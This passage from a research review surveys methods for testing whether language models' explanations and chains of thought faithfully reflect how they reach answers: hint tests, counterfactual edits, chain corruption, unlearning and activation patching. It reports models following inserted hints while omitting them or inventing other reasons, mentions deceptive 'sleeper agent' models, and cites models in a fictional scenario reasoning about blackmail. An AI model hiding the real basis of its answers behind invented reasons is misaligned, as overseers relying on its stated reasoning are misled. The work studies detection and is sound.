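Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in 40 chains from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all of which led to the inserted wrong answer without mentioning the inserted text. They removed that text from each question, added the beginning of the chain, and let the model continue. When the inserted text was false evidence, the model typically became at least 50% likely to give the wrong answer about a third of the way through the chain. When it was a bare assertion of the answer, this happened almost three quarters of the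 way through.

Defenders of hint tests can fairly reply that a chain can affect the answer and still mislead its reader about why the model gave it. The hint may lead the model to write a false claim, which may then lead it to the hinted answer. The claim influenced the answer, but a reader would not learn that the model would have argued for something else without the hint. Young writes that the definition of unfaithfulness used by Turpin and colleagues covers both the omission of a known influence and the wrong reasoning given in its place. Incompleteness can explain the omission, but not the new argument for the wrong answer.

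Chen, Benton and colleagues also provide evidence that lack of space does not explain the omissions. Young reports that the chains in their tests that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. Chen, Benton and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning increased models' use of hints, the models still acknowledged them less than 2 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues likewise trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75 percent of the time, and it increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. They call this a "completeness failure".

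That term fits what a hint test can establish. If a model switches to the hinted answer and its chain doesn't acknowledge the hint, the chain has left out something a reader needs to predict the model's behaviour. The test doesn't show whether the model's stated reasons also affected the answer. Chua and Evans similarly describe their test as measuring one specific aspect of faithfulness.

### Restating a factor or replacing it

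An added claim may describe the hint in more general terms or give a different reason altogether. In Young's example, a model given a metadata hint writes that D "appears most consistent with the expected format". No pattern matches this wording, but Sonnet classifies it as an indirect reference to the tags that listed D as the answer.

The other example comes from Zaman and Srivastava. The question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate, and the options are "magical", "closed", "broken" and "open". Without a hint, the model explained that the path must be complete and correctly chose "closed". When the metadata named "open", the model chose that instead and explained that "the path must be unobstructed", adding a claim about electricity in place of the hint.

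A judge given only the hint and the final chain could easily misjudge the first example, since "expected format" might refer to the instruction to select one option. The judge would also need the chain that the model writes without the tags. If "expected format" appears there too, the phrase probably doesn't refer to the tags. Finally, it would need chains from versions in which the tags name other options. A restatement of the hint should work equally well for any option, and "most consistent with the expected format" could support A as easily as D. "The path must be unobstructed" can support only "open", so the model would need another argument if the tags named "broken".

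Comparing broader concepts instead of words, as Matton and colleagues do, helps with some restatements. A judge could treat "frozen", "icy" and "cold" as references to the pea's temperature. But someone has to decide how broad the concept should be. If the concept is "the state of the pea", "the pea is large" also counts as a mention, and if it is "the pea", almost every explanation will mention it.

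Broader concepts don't help when the explanation gives only a consequence of the inserted word. If the model answers no because "the pea weighs 3 grams and the bird 2", the 3 grams may be its estimate for a frozen pea or a figure produced to fit the answer. To tell which, the judge would need the weights that the model gives for a frozen pea and an ordinary one in new conversations. An answer of 3 grams for the frozen pea and 1 gram for the ordinary one would suggest that the figure reflects the word "frozen", even though the word is absent from the explanation. If the model gives 1 gram for both, the word does not account for the figure, and the explanation probably gives a different reason from the one that led to the answer.

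## Rebuilding the input from the explanation and altering its statements

Counterfactual edits and hints change the question, so they can only indirectly test a claim that the explanation adds, by changing words that might have prompted it. Researchers can also start from the explanation, either building a new input from its reasons or changing one of its statements. They then check whether the model's answer matches what those reasons or the altered statement imply.

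### Turning the reasons into a new question

Atanasova and colleagues paired their counterfactual test with an input reconstruction test, in which they convert the explanation into a new input and run the model again. If the stated reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should give the same answer from those reasons alone. If the answer changes, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

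In their example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes people standing outside a building and talking to each other. The second is "The people are having a chat before going into the work building." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned the two halves of this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". For this pair, the model answered "entailment" and explained that one sentence rephrases the other.

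The rule that talking does not imply chatting is an added claim, and this result is fairly good evidence that the model did not apply it. The model more likely answered "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't indicate whether anyone is about to go into a work building.

The conversion works only when explanations have a predictable form. Most e-SNLI explanations fit templates such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers used X and Y as the new pair. Both had to be sentences with a subject and a verb, which ruled out explanations like "A dirt bike is a motorbike". In ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and the model should still reject the nonsensical one.

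| Type of model | e-SNLI inputs rebuilt (%) | Unfaithful, share of all e-SNLI (%) | Unfaithful, share of rebuilt e-SNLI (%) | Unfaithful, ComVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, explaining without an answer | 39.5 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 36.9 |
| Separate networks, explaining without an answer | 40.0 | 9.7 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| One network, explaining from an answer | 44.9 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 40.3 |
| Separate networks, explaining from an answer | 43.3 | 9.3 | 21.5 | 28.5 |

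The low rates for e-SNLI are misleading because more than half of the explanations could not be tested. About a fifth of the rest failed. The ComVE rates cover every explanation, but there are only two sentences to choose from, so a model that guessed at random would fail half the time. Passing is also easy on ComVE, since any sensible sentence, such as "Grass is green", could replace the explanation. Some failures may occur just because an explanation and a nonsensical sentence make an unusual pair, as the two sentences in a ComVE pair normally have similar wording.

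The researchers could not build a version for CoS-E. An explanation like "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" contains no pair of sentences to compare and does not determine what the new question and its options should be.

Someone could rebuild the hummingbird question by hand as "Is a 2-gram object heavier than a 1-gram object?" Any competent model would answer yes, regardless of how it had answered the original. When an explanation is a valid argument, passing this test is therefore very weak evidence that the model used it.

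### Reading the explanation as a logical relation

In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023) keep the original premise and rewrite the hypothesis. They read the explanation as a relation between two things and work out which label the new hypothesis should get if the model relied on that relation.

| Original label | Relation in the explanation | New hypothesis | Expected label |
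|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | B replaces A | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | B replaces A | Entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | One version with A, another with B | Entailment with A, neutral with B |

In one example, the premise is a photograph and the hypothesis is "There are people playing the piano." The label is "contradiction", with the explanation that the people are playing woodwind instruments. The new hypothesis, based on the explanation, is "There are people playing woodwind instruments." If the difference between the instruments was the reason for the label, the model should now answer "entailment". If it still answers "contradiction", the explanation counts as unfaithful.

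The score depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the expected label:

FTC = 1 − *d*(model's probabilities, expected label)

FTC stands for "faithfulness through counterfactuals", and *d* is a measure of distance. If *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the expected label is treated as certain, the score is 1 + log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that label. The score is 0.89 when *p* is 0.9 and −0.20 when *p* is 0.3.

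The researchers tested an image classifier whose explanations came from a separate network. The explaining network's average score was 0.126 with all its usual inputs and between −0.245 and −0.055 when it received only the photograph, only the hypothesis or only the label. The score therefore detected explanations written without the necessary information. But the formula above converts these averages back to typical probabilities of about 42 percent with all inputs and 29 to 35 percent with only one, so even the better explanations were a poor guide to the classifier's answers.

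Sia and colleagues also checked whether the score was higher when the classifier agreed with people about hypotheses that other people had written. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the Kullback–Leibler version reached 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the original label, while Wiegreffe and colleagues' comparison of robustness to noise reached 0.40 to 0.65. Sia and colleagues expected this advantage because the check closely resembles the way they calculate the score. They left out cases where people's own labels did not follow the logic of the explanation, and the results were negative when they included those cases. The paper cites a finding that only about 60 percent of human explanations for this kind of data express valid logical relations.

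Writing the new hypothesis can also introduce errors. Simple substitution combines "the boy is outside" and "A tire swing is usually installed outside" into "the boy is a tire swing". The researchers used a language model for the rewriting, which avoids some of these mistakes.

The method also assumes that the stated relation is sufficient for the label. Suppose the hypothesis had been "Two men are playing the piano" and the photograph showed women with clarinets. An explanation that mentions only the instruments would lead to "Two men are playing woodwind instruments", which is still a contradiction. The explanation would fail because it is incomplete, even if the classifier relied on the instruments. Conversely, a classifier might pass just because it recognises clarinets, without comparing them with a piano.

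In a 2022 version of the paper, Sia and colleagues note that the method is limited to natural language inference, because open-ended answers have no obvious equivalent of the three labels.

### Explanations of pictures

When the input is a photograph, the explanation has to supply the words for what the photograph shows. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) gives the example of a photo of people on a tennis court, with the question "What sport are they playing?" The model answered "tennis" and explained, "They are holding tennis rackets." The rackets are visible, so a researcher could erase them and see whether the answer changes. But the explanation also relies on the rule that people holding tennis rackets are playing tennis, which can't be erased from the photo because it isn't there.

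Ambsdorf automated a version of this deletion. A gradient method estimates how much each part of the image and each word of the question contributed to the explanation. The test then measures how the probability of the answer changes without the most important parts, and with only those parts:

NLE-comprehensiveness = average over *k* of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*<sub>k</sub>)]

NLE-sufficiency = average over *k* of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*<sub>k</sub> alone)]

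Here *m* is the probability of the original answer, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the top *k* percent of the input parts behind the explanation, with *k* set to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. These are the ERASER scores, but with the input parts selected differently. If the tennis answer also depended on the net and the players, removing the rackets would hardly lower the answer's probability, so comprehensiveness would be low.

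The tested system used one network to answer and another to write the explanation from the first network's features, the question and the answer. Ambsdorf expected explanations to become more faithful as the second network lost its direct access to the question and answer. A separate score, which compares what contributed to the answer with what contributed to the explanation, rose as expected for the text of one dataset, but not for the images or for the other dataset. The two deletion scores did not always rise and fall with it.

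One variant generated its explanations without any features from the image. For a photo of someone riding a horse and the hypothesis "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette", the standard system explained that a person cannot ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The variant explained that nobody can be in a diner and a restaurant at once. Across the dataset, the variant's explanations scored 19.15 on an automatic measure of text similarity to human explanations, and the standard system's scored 19.24, so the measure evidently does not detect whether an explanation is related to the image.

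The deletion scores have a similar limitation. They test the parts of the image that prompted the explanation, not its wording, so "They are holding badminton rackets" could score the same as the original explanation if the same pixels prompted it.

### Having the model rewrite the text

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had the models make the edits themselves. In one example, Llama 2 70B rejected a CV for a senior software engineering job. The researchers asked it for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer, and it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. This edit implies that a computer science degree, which was absent from the original CV, would have changed the model's answer. The researchers tested this directly in a new session by giving the model the edited CV, which it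 accepted.

They also tested two kinds of deletion. In one, the model lists the words needed to determine the answer, and the researchers redact them. In the other, the model redacts the text itself. The explanation passes if the model, given the redacted text in a new session, answers "unknown".

The results varied with the model and the task. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the most faithful explanations were rewrites for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's rewrites passed consistently only on film reviews, and its lists of words were faithful only on two of the other tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

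A model can pass these checks without insight into the answer. It can rewrite an entire review to reverse its sentiment, or answer "unknown" whenever it sees a redaction mark. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that blacking out the whole text would also pass, but they did not see models do this. They had no way to test free-text explanations of the edits, so they told the models not to give any and deleted those that appeared anyway. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses these three checks to test whether training makes explanations more faithful.

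In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) adapted the rewriting check to free text. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. It then answers the original question in a new session, with the edited explanation as context. If it gives the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. In the hummingbird example, the edit might raise the pea's weight to 3 grams.

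This alters the added claim itself, but a model that ignored weights the first time could still base its answer on the new figure once it was in the prompt. Many of the explanations in the study also supported the correct answer to a question that the model got wrong. Passing the test cannot show that such an explanation describes how the model reached its own, different answer. Another faithfulness score in the study gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

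*Position* (2026) proposes changing the prompt instead, using the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought, and checking whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. In the hummingbird example, a researcher could replace the pea with a berry whose weight the model puts at 3 grams. The prompt would not have to state the new weight, so the model would still have to supply it.

### Cutting and corrupting a chain of thought

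Researchers can also alter a chain of thought while it can still affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic:

- They cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
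- They paraphrased the beginning of the chain and let the model continue, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the whole chain with filler (rows of dots), in case the model only benefited from having more text to process.

In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on a figure in its chain of reasoning. In the question, 30 percent of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent, which was one of the options. The inserted mistake changed 24 percent to 20 percent. The model continued from the wrong figure and got 6 percent, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67 percent.

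The table shows how much this varied between tasks. Each score in the two middle columns is the area above a curve that plots how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without and with the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28, 43 |
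| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42, 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68, 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71, 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59, 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82, 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88, 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96, 96 |

On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time. On the three science tasks with the lowest rates, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. A chain could also affect answers without improving them, as it did on LogiQA. Paraphrasing the chain hardly affected accuracy, so hidden information in the wording did not explain the benefit. Extra processing did not explain it either, because filler never raised accuracy.

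On seven of the eight tasks, the chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) complicates this conclusion. It estimates how much each step affects the answer in current open reasoning models, and larger models generally had fewer steps with almost no effect. Still, about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's steps had almost no effect. Most of these ineffective steps were intermediate calculations, and some were passages in which a model seemed to check its own work.

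The difference may come from the tasks. Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, many of which a large model could answer without any reasoning, while the later study included competition mathematics. Lanham and colleagues' experiments with addition support this explanation, because models relied less on the chain when the sums were easier.

### Conclusions left in the text

When altering an explanation changes the answer, the model may only have copied the explanation's last statement. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), cutting off the end of a chain of thought had less effect than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied directly. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that sensitivity to corrupted reasoning depends on where the chain states the answer. Such a model does use its chain, but perhaps only the final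 line, in which case the reasons before it could have no effect on the answer.

The same problem can hide the influence of a fact. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small Qwen models acting as agents had to decide whether to move a file that might be locked. The researchers reversed what the models' reasoning stated about the lock and left the rest unchanged. When the file was locked, this edit raised the log-probability of moving it only about a quarter as much as swapping the whole reasoning did, and no edited reasoning led a model to move it. Across both models and both versions of the task, the edit changed the decision about moving the file only once. The models probably followed the conclusion or plan that remained in the text, and the original statement about the lock could still have led to it.

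*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, so no later conclusion remains. The model then has to answer from an unfinished argument that ends in an error, an input it would not normally receive.

### Text that the model would not have written

Unnatural text is a problem for most of these tests. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA because the model had not seen such text in training. Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots in their filler test because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. Madsen and colleagues object to inserted errors such as "2 + 3 = 6" because a model may treat them as typos and silently correct them.

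*Thought Branches* (2025) tested how much the source of a replacement sentence matters. The researchers replaced individual sentences in the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had almost no effect. The reasoning that followed often did not reflect them or quickly returned to the earlier plan. Sentences that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects, and for some sentences the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing fell by up to 100 percent.

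Earlier tests with artificial edits may therefore have understated how much models depend on their reasoning. But sentences about self-preservation had little influence on the decision with any of the methods. This is better evidence against a stated reason than a handwritten edit that fails to change the decision, because the model wrote the alternative text itself.

Artificial text can also influence a model too much. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked about them, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. Short irrelevant insertions sometimes distracted larger models more than smaller ones. If an answer changes after a sentence is replaced, the cause might therefore be the disruption rather than the model's reliance on the original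 sentence.

### Facts that remain in the weights

Even a perfectly natural edit changes only the text. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the model is asked what light and sound have in common, and its chain of thought includes the statement that light can travel through a vacuum while sound needs matter. Deleting that sentence leaves the fact in the model's weights. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have used the fact, or it may have retrieved it from the weights.

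This probably explains part of the pattern in the table. The model had to calculate the 7.2 percent in the question about televisions, so it can't simply recall that figure when the step is deleted. The science questions depend more on background knowledge, and on ARC Easy the model was right 96 percent of the time without any chain. Cutting a chain therefore tests intermediate results better than it tests background facts, which are the added claims that most need testing.

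Changing a stated fact doesn't show whether the model used that fact to reach its original answer. Suppose the chain for the hummingbird question gives the pea's weight as 1 gram, and a researcher changes it to 3. If the model now answers no, it can use a weight given in the chain, but its original answer may still have come from the idea that birds are big. If it still answers yes, it may have relied on that idea, or it may have used its stored figure instead of the altered one. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to change what the model has stored, which unlearning methods aim to do.

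## Erasing knowledge and intervening inside the model

Most of the tests described so far change some text and check how the model's output changes. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use one set of parameters to answer questions and another to explain its answers, and the two would still agree if it had learned both tasks well. Their extreme example is a "sleeper agent", a model whose consistent outputs hide deceptive inner workings.

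Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several existing tests on the same models and tasks, and the results differed more widely than they should if the tests measured a single property. Self-consistency may also not be strictly necessary for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that a model could give contradictory answers using the same parameters, and Camburu and colleagues' two contradictory explanations about the dog and the Husky could both be faithful.

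### Faithfulness to the text and to the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A chain of thought has contextual faithfulness if the model's answer depends on the chain's text, and parametric faithfulness if the chain matches the stored knowledge the model uses to answer.

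When researchers edit a model's chain of thought, the model may recall a deleted fact from its parameters or accept an altered fact that it would never have produced itself. Tutek and colleagues argue that experiments on text cannot rule out either possibility, so a test of parametric faithfulness has to change the parameters. This approach suits background facts, because the question does not state them and the model usually has to supply them from its parameters.

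### Unlearning one sentence at a time

Their method, FUR (short for "faithfulness by unlearning reasoning steps"), uses machine unlearning, which is further training intended to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. It has five steps:

1. The model answers a question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the answers match, because otherwise the model probably did not reason in the same way both times.
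2. They split the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to give a lower probability to the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. The training also penalises changes in the copy's predictions for four sentences from other chains.
4. They check that the sentence has become less likely and that the copy's other abilities have survived.
5. They ask the copy the original question, without letting it reason first, and compare its answer with the original model's.

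The training changes only the part of each layer that earlier research had identified as a store of facts. In the last step, the copy answers without first writing out a chain of reasoning, because the chain could supply the missing fact again.

The fourth step uses three measurements. Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the erased sentence *r*:

efficacy = [*p*(*r*) before − *p*(*r*) after] / *p*(*r*) before

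Specificity is the share of answers that stay the same on 20 other questions from the same dataset. The researchers also compared accuracy on the MMLU exam questions before and after unlearning.

Tutek and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini on five multiple-choice datasets. Average specificity was between 94.8 and 99.5 percent, and average MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. Average efficacy ranged from 11.0 to 72.1 percent. "Erasing" is too strong a word for some of these results, because the sentence they targeted was almost as likely as before. They did not try to reduce its probability to zero, because this would probably have damaged the model's fluency.

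### Scoring a chain and its sentences

There are two scores. Let *M* be the original model, *y* its answer, *M*<sub>i</sub> the copy that has unlearned sentence *i*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> that copy's answer. The hard score applies to a whole chain:

FF-HARD = 1 if *y*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *y* for at least one sentence *i*, and 0 otherwise

The soft score applies to each sentence and measures how much probability the original answer has lost:

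FF-SOFT(*i*) = *P*(*y* | *M*) − *P*(*y* | *M*<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose the original model directly answers "yes" to the hummingbird question with probability 0.90, and its chain of thought has three sentences. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Sentence unlearned | Probability of "yes" afterwards | FF-SOFT |
|---|---|---|
| A hummingbird weighs 2 grams | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A pea weighs 1 gram | 0.35 | 0.55 |
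| 2 grams is more than 1 gram | 0.92 | −0.02 |

Unlearning the pea's weight changes the answer to "no", so FF-HARD is 1. The soft scores suggest that the pea's weight mattered most and that the third sentence did not matter. Scores can be slightly negative, like the last one, because unlearning can also make the original answer more likely.

FF-HARD is lenient because it counts a whole chain as faithful if even one sentence is influential. Tutek and colleagues argue that such a sentence shows the chain has captured the gist of the model's reasoning. But a chain with one fact that the model used and seven that it did not would also score 1, and longer chains have more chances to pass.

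### How often the answers changed

Unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22.2 to 85.7 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Each cell in the table below lists this percentage first, then the percentage of cases in which inserting a mistake into the text of the chain changed the answer.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
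| ARC Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

Unlearning changed more answers than adding mistakes did in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. However, their version of the mistake test left the rest of the chain in place. In an example about whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the altered sentence described him as a talented mathematician, but the following sentences kept the argument that his lyrics have little to do with mathematics. A model that followed that argument would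 keep its original answer even if it relied heavily on the chain.

Unlearning one sentence at a time changed the answer less often, 8 to 32 percent of the time across the four datasets with single-sentence results.

Tutek and colleagues also had the altered models write new chains of thought. A language model used as a judge classified 67 to 94 percent of the new chains as supporting a different answer from the original chain. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning had a deeper effect than changing the chosen option. But they selected cases in which the altered model had changed its answer both with and without a chain, so one would expect most of the new chains to support a new answer.

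In a separate study, 15 volunteers rated how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, with one person rating each sentence. The ratings correlated with FF-SOFT at only 0.15, though some of that weakness may be noise from using single ratings. Even so, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because the sentences people found most supportive usually weren't the ones that influenced the model most.

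### Whether unlearning itself changes the answers

Unlearning might change an answer by damaging the model, whether or not the model had relied on the erased fact. Tutek and colleagues' preliminary experiments show how much the strength of the unlearning matters. They tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, on 30 questions per dataset. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge:

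| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.000005 | 13.1 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 0.00001 | 35.2 | 97.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.00003 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.00005 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |

Increasing only the learning rate raised the share of chains counted as faithful from 7 to 70 percent. For the main experiments, the researchers chose the setting with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95 percent or more. The percentages in the main table depend on that threshold, so they do not estimate how often these models reason faithfully.

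Across models and datasets, the correlation between efficacy and FF-HARD was 0.889. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, since more thorough unlearning changes more answers. But the same correlation would appear if stronger training disrupted the model's answers in general. Specificity fell from 99.2 to 81.2 percent, so the training did disrupt answers to other questions.

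Such disruption can't explain all the results. At the chosen settings, unlearning a sentence changed the answers to the 20 other questions 0.5 to 5.2 percent of the time on the four datasets with results for single sentences. For every model and dataset, it changed the answer to the sentence's own question at least three times as often. The figures for the other questions are averages over all five rounds of unlearning, so they may understate the damage after the last round, but a threefold difference is hard to attribute to that alone.

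The effect could still be specific to the question's topic rather than to the stated reason. Training a model to avoid "pea", "weighs" and "gram" may weaken everything it has stored about peas, including that they are small. A stronger control would unlearn a sentence about peas that the model had not given as a reason, such as "peas grow in pods". If that changed the answer just as often, a changed answer after unlearning the pea's weight would not be evidence that the model had used the weight.

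Sentences that state the conclusion are another problem. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, unlearning the sentence that named the model's answer made that answer less likely. This may show only that unlearning discouraged the model from giving that answer.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Tutek and colleagues describe the rate of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that the changes really result from losing the targeted knowledge. When an answer does not change, there are three possible explanations:

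- The unlearning failed to remove the knowledge.
- The model had another way to reach the answer, such as a general idea that birds are bigger than vegetables.
- The model did not use the stated reason, so the explanation was unfaithful.

In the hummingbird example, unlearning makes "1 gram" less likely but does not determine what replaces it. If the model then estimates the pea's weight at half a gram, it can compare the weights as its explanation describes and still answer yes. Only a new estimate of more than 2 grams would make a faithful model change its answer. Knowledge editing, which replaces a stored fact with a chosen alternative, would give a clearer prediction, and researchers have used it to check tests of faithfulness.

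The choice of questions also limits what FUR can measure. It excludes every question on which the chain of thought changed the model's answer, even though the text of the chain matters most there. Tutek and colleagues also chose questions about facts because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The exclusion should not matter for post-hoc explanations, because the model has already answered without a chain. Tutek and colleagues write that their general approach also applies to other free-text explanations, but they tested only chains of thought.

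Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, point out that unlearning tests only knowledge that the chain states. If a hint or prejudice decided the answer but the chain never mentions it, there is no sentence about it to unlearn. The chain could still score well because it states a minor fact that also had some influence.

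### Training for one kind of faithfulness and testing for the other

Sun and colleagues studied whether contextual and parametric faithfulness improve together. They had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question, then scored the chains with one test. They trained each model either to imitate its highest-scoring chains or to prefer them to its lowest-scoring ones, and measured how its scores on the other tests changed. Their parametric score was the share of sentences that changed the answer when the model unlearned them, a stricter measure than FF-HARD.

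Training on the parametric score improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training on a contextual score improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 comparisons. The two kinds of faithfulness therefore seem related, but the improvements were small. Even training on the parametric score itself raised it by only about 0.05 on OpenBookQA and 0.03 on LogiQA, on a scale from 0 to 1.

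The contextual tests were less consistent with one another. Training on one test that alters the chain of thought improved the score on another such test in only 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank's view that these tests do not all measure the same thing.

Training on the parametric score also led models to refer more explicitly to facts relevant to the question, so it directly affected added claims. The models may have become better at stating the facts they used. They may also have learned to write sentences that unlearning can disrupt more easily, because a sentence full of facts about the topic contains more for unlearning to remove.

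### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching leaves the weights as they are and changes a model's activations while it processes a question. In the hummingbird example, a researcher would run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original question and answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90. The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered question, such as one with "ant" in place of "hummingbird", and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.20.
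3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered question again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved one from the clean run. If the probability rises to 0.70, that activation has restored 0.50 of the lost probability.

Repeating the third run for every layer and word position gives a grid of effects, which shows where the model carried the information that determined the answer.

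Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, made one such grid for the answer and another for the explanation, and measured faithfulness as the cosine similarity between the two, much as CC-SHAP does with the contributions of input words. They tested six Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on three datasets. Models further trained to follow instructions and human preferences tended to give more faithful explanations than base models. CC-SHAP gave a similar result for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

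The method also shares CC-SHAP's weaknesses. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (2025) objects that such methods identify which parts of a model contribute without analysing what those parts represent. For example, an activation at the word "pea" might matter to both the answer and the explanation because it represents a weight of 1 gram or because it represents something small and green, and the score could be the same in either case.

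Patching results can also serve as training data for explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to describe in words what patching would do to a model's output. Each model described its own results better than the other model did, even though both were trained on the same task. This suggests that a model can draw on some information about itself that another model lacks. But a model that can describe the effects of patching might still invent reasons when a user asks why it gave an answer.

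### Replacing an intermediate fact

To test whether a particular fact influenced an answer, researchers need to know which activations represent that fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a more interpretable "replacement model" with 30 million features to imitate parts of Haiku. A feature is a pattern that is active in only some contexts and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they graphed how the active features influenced one another and the output, then tested the graph's predictions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

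One prompt asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt did not mention Texas, but the graph included Texas features between the features for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had explained its answer by stating that Dallas is in Texas, this experiment would have been strong evidence that the claim was faithful. The explanation would still have been incomplete, because the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

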